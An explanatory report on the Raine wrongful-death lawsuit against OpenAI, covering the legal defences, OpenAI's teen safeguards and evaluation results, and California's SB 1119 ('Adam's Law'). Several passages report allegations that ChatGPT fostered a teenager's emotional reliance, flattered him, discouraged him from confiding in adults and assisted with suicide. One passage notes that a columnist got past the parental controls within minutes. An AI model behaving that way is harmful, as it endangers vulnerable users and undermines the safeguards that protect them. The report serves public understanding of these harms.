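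The Raines also have an advantage because the wrongful-death claim belongs to them and they are not known to have signed a waiver. This alone might not be enough, because California courts have let an adult's signed waiver defeat a claim by relatives. But even a valid waiver cannot excuse fraud, deliberate injury or gross negligence, and a manufacturer cannot use one to escape strict liability to an injured consumer.

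The parental-consent rule may be more useful to OpenAI as evidence than as a contract term, since the company could use it to argue that the parents should have supervised Adam's use. Raine told the senators that he and his wife had believed ChatGPT was "simply a homework helper", which suggests that they knew Adam used it but not how. If so, any consent they gave was based on a mistaken idea of the product, which is relevant to the family's claim that OpenAI failed to warn them. Asked about terms that force disputes into private arbitration, Raine said companies should not "hide behind fine print" to conceal evidence of harm to children.

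### The request for memorial records

OpenAI probably requested the memorial footage, the list of mourners and the names of Adam's supervisors because it is looking for other causes of Adam's death. Mourners might know about earlier crises, trouble at school or the times when Adam said he had asked for help. Eulogies could describe his state of mind. The footage might also be relevant to the damages the family seeks for the loss of their relationship with Adam.

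Edelson accused the company of going after grieving parents. California allows broad requests for evidence, including material that would be inadmissible at trial but might lead to admissible evidence. The state constitution also protects privacy, so a judge can weigh a serious intrusion against the need for the information and ask whether a less intrusive method would do. The request for the supervisors' names seems easy to justify, as teachers, coaches and relatives may be important witnesses. The request for memorial footage is much harder to justify, because most mourners would know nothing about Adam's use of ChatGPT and OpenAI could identify his close friends by asking for their names. In its December statement, OpenAI said it would seek only relevant information, but it did not mention the memorial services.

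### The Garcia ruling

The best-known earlier ruling on chatbots and suicide comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal suit in Florida over the death of Sewell Setzer. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful attachment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the strict-liability and negligence claims continue. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices also survived, but that Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

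Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project emphasise that Conway also kept Character.AI's two co-founders in the case. That ruling concerned whether a Florida court had authority over the two men, not whether they were liable, so it may help the Raines less against Sam Altman than it seems to.

*Garcia* does not bind the San Francisco court, because a federal trial judge's ruling binds no other court and Conway was applying Florida product liability law. A California judge can still adopt her reasoning, but she ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway refused to let the companies appeal immediately, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court tested her conclusions.

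### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

In the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services, so if the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines lose their strict-liability claims for defective design and failure to warn.

Accepting OpenAI's description would not decide *Raine*, because the family make the same allegations about design and warnings in negligence, which does not require a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in predicting that it would be "dispositive" (decide the case). In negligence, the family would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which makes the company's internal records more important.

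Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims concerned particular design features. A federal judge in California took a similar approach to social media in 2023, examining each disputed function separately.

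OpenAI has better support in California's trial courts. In March 2023, a state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta after finding Facebook "more akin to a service". That October, the judge overseeing California's coordinated social-media cases ruled that the platforms were not products, but allowed a negligence claim to proceed. Neither ruling binds the judge in *Raine*, but they make it a real possibility that the strict-liability claims will fail and negligence will remain for trial.

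The family's best response is to focus on what OpenAI built and supplied to everyone, such as memory that is on by default and the lack of an automatic end to dangerous conversations. In 1991 a federal appeal court, applying California law, refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom guide that had allegedly led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. A complaint mainly about ChatGPT's words would look more like that case, while a complaint about its features would look more like a case about a badly designed machine.

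Even if the court finds that ChatGPT is a product, its design is unusually hard to assess. National Law Review points out that a language model's specific replies do not come from specific lines of code, so a plaintiff may struggle to identify the defect and a safer alternative. This problem is serious for a claim about a single sentence in a reply, but smaller for a claim that OpenAI should have ended certain conversations, because engineers can build and test a feature that does so.

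### Section 230 and free speech

OpenAI has pleaded Section 230, which covers only information "provided by another information content provider". The law counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so the defence depends on whether OpenAI is responsible, even in part, for ChatGPT's replies.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the *Daily Journal* that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. OpenAI could argue that the model builds its replies from patterns in other people's writing and in response to a user's prompts. But no other person wrote the replies Adam received. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

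The social-media cases also suggest that the Section 230 defence is weak. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected Section 230 arguments and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Those companies had a stronger claim to protection because their users wrote most of the content. Section 230 is probably the least threatening to the Raines of OpenAI's main defences, although an appeal court has yet to settle how it applies to chatbots.

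The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a separate defence. NBC's account of OpenAI's answer mentions Section 230 but not the First Amendment. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in the Florida State University case, so it may do the same in San Francisco. A victim's widow is contesting that defence in the Florida case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

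In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and left that question open for later in the case. According to Futurism, she wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM (large language model) is the kind of system behind both chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project goes further than the ruling when it summarises it as meaning that the outputs "are not protected speech".

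Two California cases may offer better guidance. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court relied on the First Amendment and found that Osbourne had not interacted live with particular listeners. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station responsible after its live contest encouraged teenagers to race across Los Angeles and one of them forced another driver off the road. The court rejected the station's free-speech defence.

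ChatGPT seems closer to the radio station, because it answered Adam individually and adapted to what he wrote. But some of its replies might resemble the information in a protected book. The family can reduce the risk that the replies are protected by basing their claims on ChatGPT's memory, the missing alerts and the failure to stop the conversations. A court could order changes to those features without deciding which opinions ChatGPT may express.

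### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

A California law, AB 316, limits another possible defence. A company that develops, alters or uses AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Governor of California, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership*). OpenAI could not answer the Raines simply by arguing that nobody at the company chose ChatGPT's words.

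AB 316 does not make a developer automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the blame, which are OpenAI's main arguments. A defendant can also argue that no safer design was feasible. The law took effect in January 2026, after Adam's death, and California courts usually presume that new laws do not apply to past events. A judge might still apply it to a later trial as a rule about permissible defences. It may make little difference in *Raine*, since OpenAI's reported defences do not include a claim that the AI acted autonomously.

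### The court's progress

At a hearing on 24 July 2026, the judge in the coordinated proceeding began to plan how the cases would move forward. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

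A federal court may reach some of the same questions sooner. In April 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a San Francisco federal suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a mentally ill man's delusions before a murder-suicide. OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, but he did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable. A later decision on ChatGPT's design could influence the state court but would not bind it.

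## What should change: ChatGPT's safeguards, the family's demands and new laws

OpenAI, the Raines and California's legislators have different ideas about how to prevent another death like Adam's. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to get better at recognising users in danger and directing them to people who can help. The Raines think a chatbot should not act as a teenager's friend at all. Legislators have written parts of both ideas into law, and most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

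### OpenAI's safeguards

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI explained how ChatGPT's protections could fail in a long conversation. The chatbot might give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The company also said that its automated moderation sometimes underestimated how serious content was. Both admissions fit the family's allegations. OpenAI did not name Adam, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to publish the explanation earlier than planned.

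A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan and promised parental controls within a month. The company said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the plans.

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off its memory, voice mode and image generation. Linking also reduces graphic content and romantic or violent role-play. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent will be notified.

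Parents who link their account to their teenager's also receive distress alerts unless they opt out. When OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it sees signs of acute distress. The alert warns of a risk without revealing what the teenager wrote, and OpenAI did not say who the reviewers were, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025).

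An alert like this might have told the Raines what they learned only after Adam's death. But they would have had to link their accounts to his first, and they thought he was using ChatGPT for homework. A *Washington Post* columnist also got past the controls within minutes, and OpenAI concedes that they are not foolproof.

Alerts also reduce confidentiality. A teenager who expects a parent to find out may say less or switch to a chatbot without alerts. If the parent is the source of the distress, an alert could make things worse. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and says it would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

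Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents never link an account. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours of use and the age the user gave. If it predicts that they are, ChatGPT applies its teen protections. An adult mistaken for a minor can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image.

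Users who accept the teen version need not prove their age, which limits the privacy lost to identity checks. Age prediction still relies on analysing how people use ChatGPT, including the general topics they discuss. Predicting his age might have made little difference to Adam, since the family say ChatGPT's memory already recorded that he was 16.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for younger users. In October 2025 it set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which has advised it on parental controls and alerts. It also published a Teen Safety Blueprint outlining its approach. In December it added under-18 principles to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, recommended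 that adults thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI.

The company went further in August 2026 with a separate teen version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should avoid romantic talk with under-18s, and should neither suggest to them that it can feel emotions nor foster their emotional reliance on it. This is the closest OpenAI has come to the family's position. However, OpenAI's Model Spec only describes how ChatGPT is meant to behave, and the replies Adam allegedly received broke an earlier version of it.

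OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The under-18 principles probably still apply, because the next day OpenAI announced stricter limits on teenagers' questions about weapons (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026).

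Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) predicted that the teen version would revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

### How many users are at risk, and how well ChatGPT responds

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is also 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million people.

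To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of risk, had clinicians review them, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. Because these cases are so rare, small errors can greatly distort the count. If 1,500 people in a million were really at risk, a system that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would report about 2,500. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change substantially. The estimates also do not show how many of these users were teenagers.

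OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The company also said the updated model met its standard 91% of the time in an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. On a new set of long conversations, OpenAI put reliability above 95%.

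OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the test's 9% failure rate does not mean ChatGPT fails in 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. But the company also wrote the standard and built the automated grader. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short summaries of earlier safety concerns to help it notice danger that builds gradually. OpenAI reports that this improved ChatGPT's performance on suicide and self-harm cases by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. That percentage alone does not show how many unsafe replies remain.

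Independent tests have had more mixed results. In a study published on the day the Raines sued, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, but all three were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they did not test the long conversations in which OpenAI says its safeguards weaken.

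Later in 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and a Stanford psychiatry lab tested leading chatbots in longer conversations. They found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide but still missed warning signs as conversations went on, which is closer to what the Raines describe. Both studies predate ChatGPT for Teens, so they are better evidence of a recurring weakness than of how the teen version performs now.

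### The family's answer

Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. His written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), described how ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant and then, he alleged, to "suicide coach". He said that when the family searched Adam's phone, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. He asked OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o immediately.

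OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, five months after the hearing. The company said it did so because few people still chose the model, and there is no clear evidence that the family's demand prompted the removal.

Altman had discussed the case in an interview with Tucker Carlson the week before the hearing. He estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves, and said that "maybe we could have been more proactive". Raine replied in his testimony that "maybe" was not good enough. He also quoted Altman's recommendation, in a talk the day Adam died, to release AI systems to get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", and asked, "Low stakes for who?"

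Raine also said that OpenAI knew who these 1,500 people were, but Altman's estimate does not support that, since he had not counted them from chat logs. He started from roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, because about a tenth of the world's population did.

On the day of the hearing, Altman published an essay that put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. He wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user with suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Three weeks earlier, the company had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

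In October, Senator Cory Booker asked Raine when chatbot providers should end dangerous conversations. Raine answered that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with minors at all, because such conversations replace ones with people who could intervene. He told Senator Adam Schiff that making parents responsible for a dangerous product was "offensive" and ineffective. He wanted Congress to require safety testing and penalise companies that put children at risk.

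A complete ban on these conversations has risks too. Some teenagers may tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else, and an abrupt refusal could seem like another rejection. OpenAI instead wants ChatGPT to keep talking and encourage them to seek help, but its safeguards can weaken as the conversation goes on. Ending the chat by connecting the teenager directly to a crisis counsellor would reduce both problems, though the teenager might still refuse the call.

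The family objects to more than conversations about suicide. "AI companionship is a deception at its core," Matthew Raine told Darrow in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son’s death*. He accepts AI as a research tool but objects to its use of first-person pronouns and its "fake empathy", which he calls a design choice. Maria Raine advises parents not to let their children use ChatGPT. Her advice is stricter than the lawsuit's demands for age verification and parental consent.

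If companies followed this principle, a lonely teenager might lose a source of comfort, and a ban on "I" would not by itself stop a chatbot from flattering its users. But Adam's alleged dependence began well before his final crisis, so a safeguard that responds only to suicidal language would have missed its early stages.

The Raines also backed two California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, and Maria travelled to Albany to support New York bills that she said passed unanimously. Matthew hoped that Adam's death had "played some role" in the changes since.

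### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's first companion-chatbot law, in January 2025, before Adam died, so the Raines' case could not have inspired it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. As signed, it required companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial when users might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. For users known to be minors, it also required a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material.

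Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. Newsom said it was so broad that it might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. This was a serious objection because no developer can promise that a general-purpose chatbot will never fail, so even students who use ChatGPT only for schoolwork could have lost access.

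The two legislators joined Assemblymember Buffy Wicks to write SB 1119, which lets teenagers use companion chatbots under detailed conditions. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The Raines' influence is much easier to document on this law than on OpenAI's product changes, because they campaigned for the bill, the legislators named it after Adam, and the statute uses the title "Adam's Law".

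The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions collected by CalMatters (2026) would have created a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, let families seek punitive damages, and had the attorney general publish a yearly report on safety audits. The final law includes none of these provisions.

Wicks said the authors had negotiated with "stakeholders" for months, but the text does not show who asked for each change. OpenAI had a clear interest in the outcome. In January 2026 it had joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. Groups lobbied for both weaker and stronger rules. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* records a complaint from the American Innovators Network about the cost to startups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute considered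 the companion bill too weak. The final version of SB 1119 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032, a threshold OpenAI far exceeds.

### What Adam's Law would require for a 16-year-old in danger

Most of the duties apply from 1 July 2027. ChatGPT would probably count as a companion chatbot, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how its maker markets it (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

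OpenAI would first have to establish the user's age or give everyone the law's main protections for children. In an app, it would usually receive an age range from the phone's operating system or app store. On the web, it would need another method that meets rules the attorney general is due to finish by the end of 2026. The draft allows facial age estimation and government identification, but not a user's own statement of age. Eichen and Leong do not list behavioural prediction among the accepted methods, so OpenAI's present system may not be enough. More users might then have to scan their faces or show identification.

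The 16-year-old's account would start with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, about half of Adam's alleged daily use by March 2025. Notifications would be off. Memory of past conversations would also be off unless OpenAI had effective controls to stop it from weakening safety measures. Only a parent with a linked account could change these settings.

The law also requires reasonable measures against many of the behaviours alleged in *Raine*. A chatbot should not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, claim a special understanding of them, flatter them excessively or discourage them from confiding in an appropriate adult. If the child mentioned suicide, OpenAI would have to clearly refer them to a crisis service.

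The strictest duty begins when the company "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) then requires "at least one" of two actions:

- notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notice;
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

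**If OpenAI offered the direct crisis line, it would therefore not have to tell a parent, even one with a linked account.** The legislators' press release gives the impression that parental notice is mandatory. A teenager without a linked account, like Adam, could be offered only the crisis line, and could decline to use it without anyone at home knowing.

This protects teenagers who have good reason to fear their parents, but the law already exempts notices that could endanger a child, so the legislature could have required both actions in other cases. The duty also depends on OpenAI recognising the danger. If its monitoring made a mistake like the zero score it allegedly gave Adam's final photograph, OpenAI might take neither action.

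If OpenAI knew that a child had died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with ChatGPT, it would have to notify a parent where practicable, unless it had already done so. It would also have to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This addresses one of Matthew Raine's complaints to the Senate, that his family found out about the chats only by chance.

Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children, or parents acting for them, could sue under the law for actual damages over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings or required safeguards, but not over a failure to notify parents after a death. The law leaves other claims intact, so future families could still bring product liability or negligence suits like the Raines'.

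### Congress and the regulators

Two federal bills would go further. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs. The GUARD Act, introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Neither appears to have become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

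The Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The agency does not appear to have published its findings. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 could obtain court orders before Congress acts, but their cases are less than two months old.
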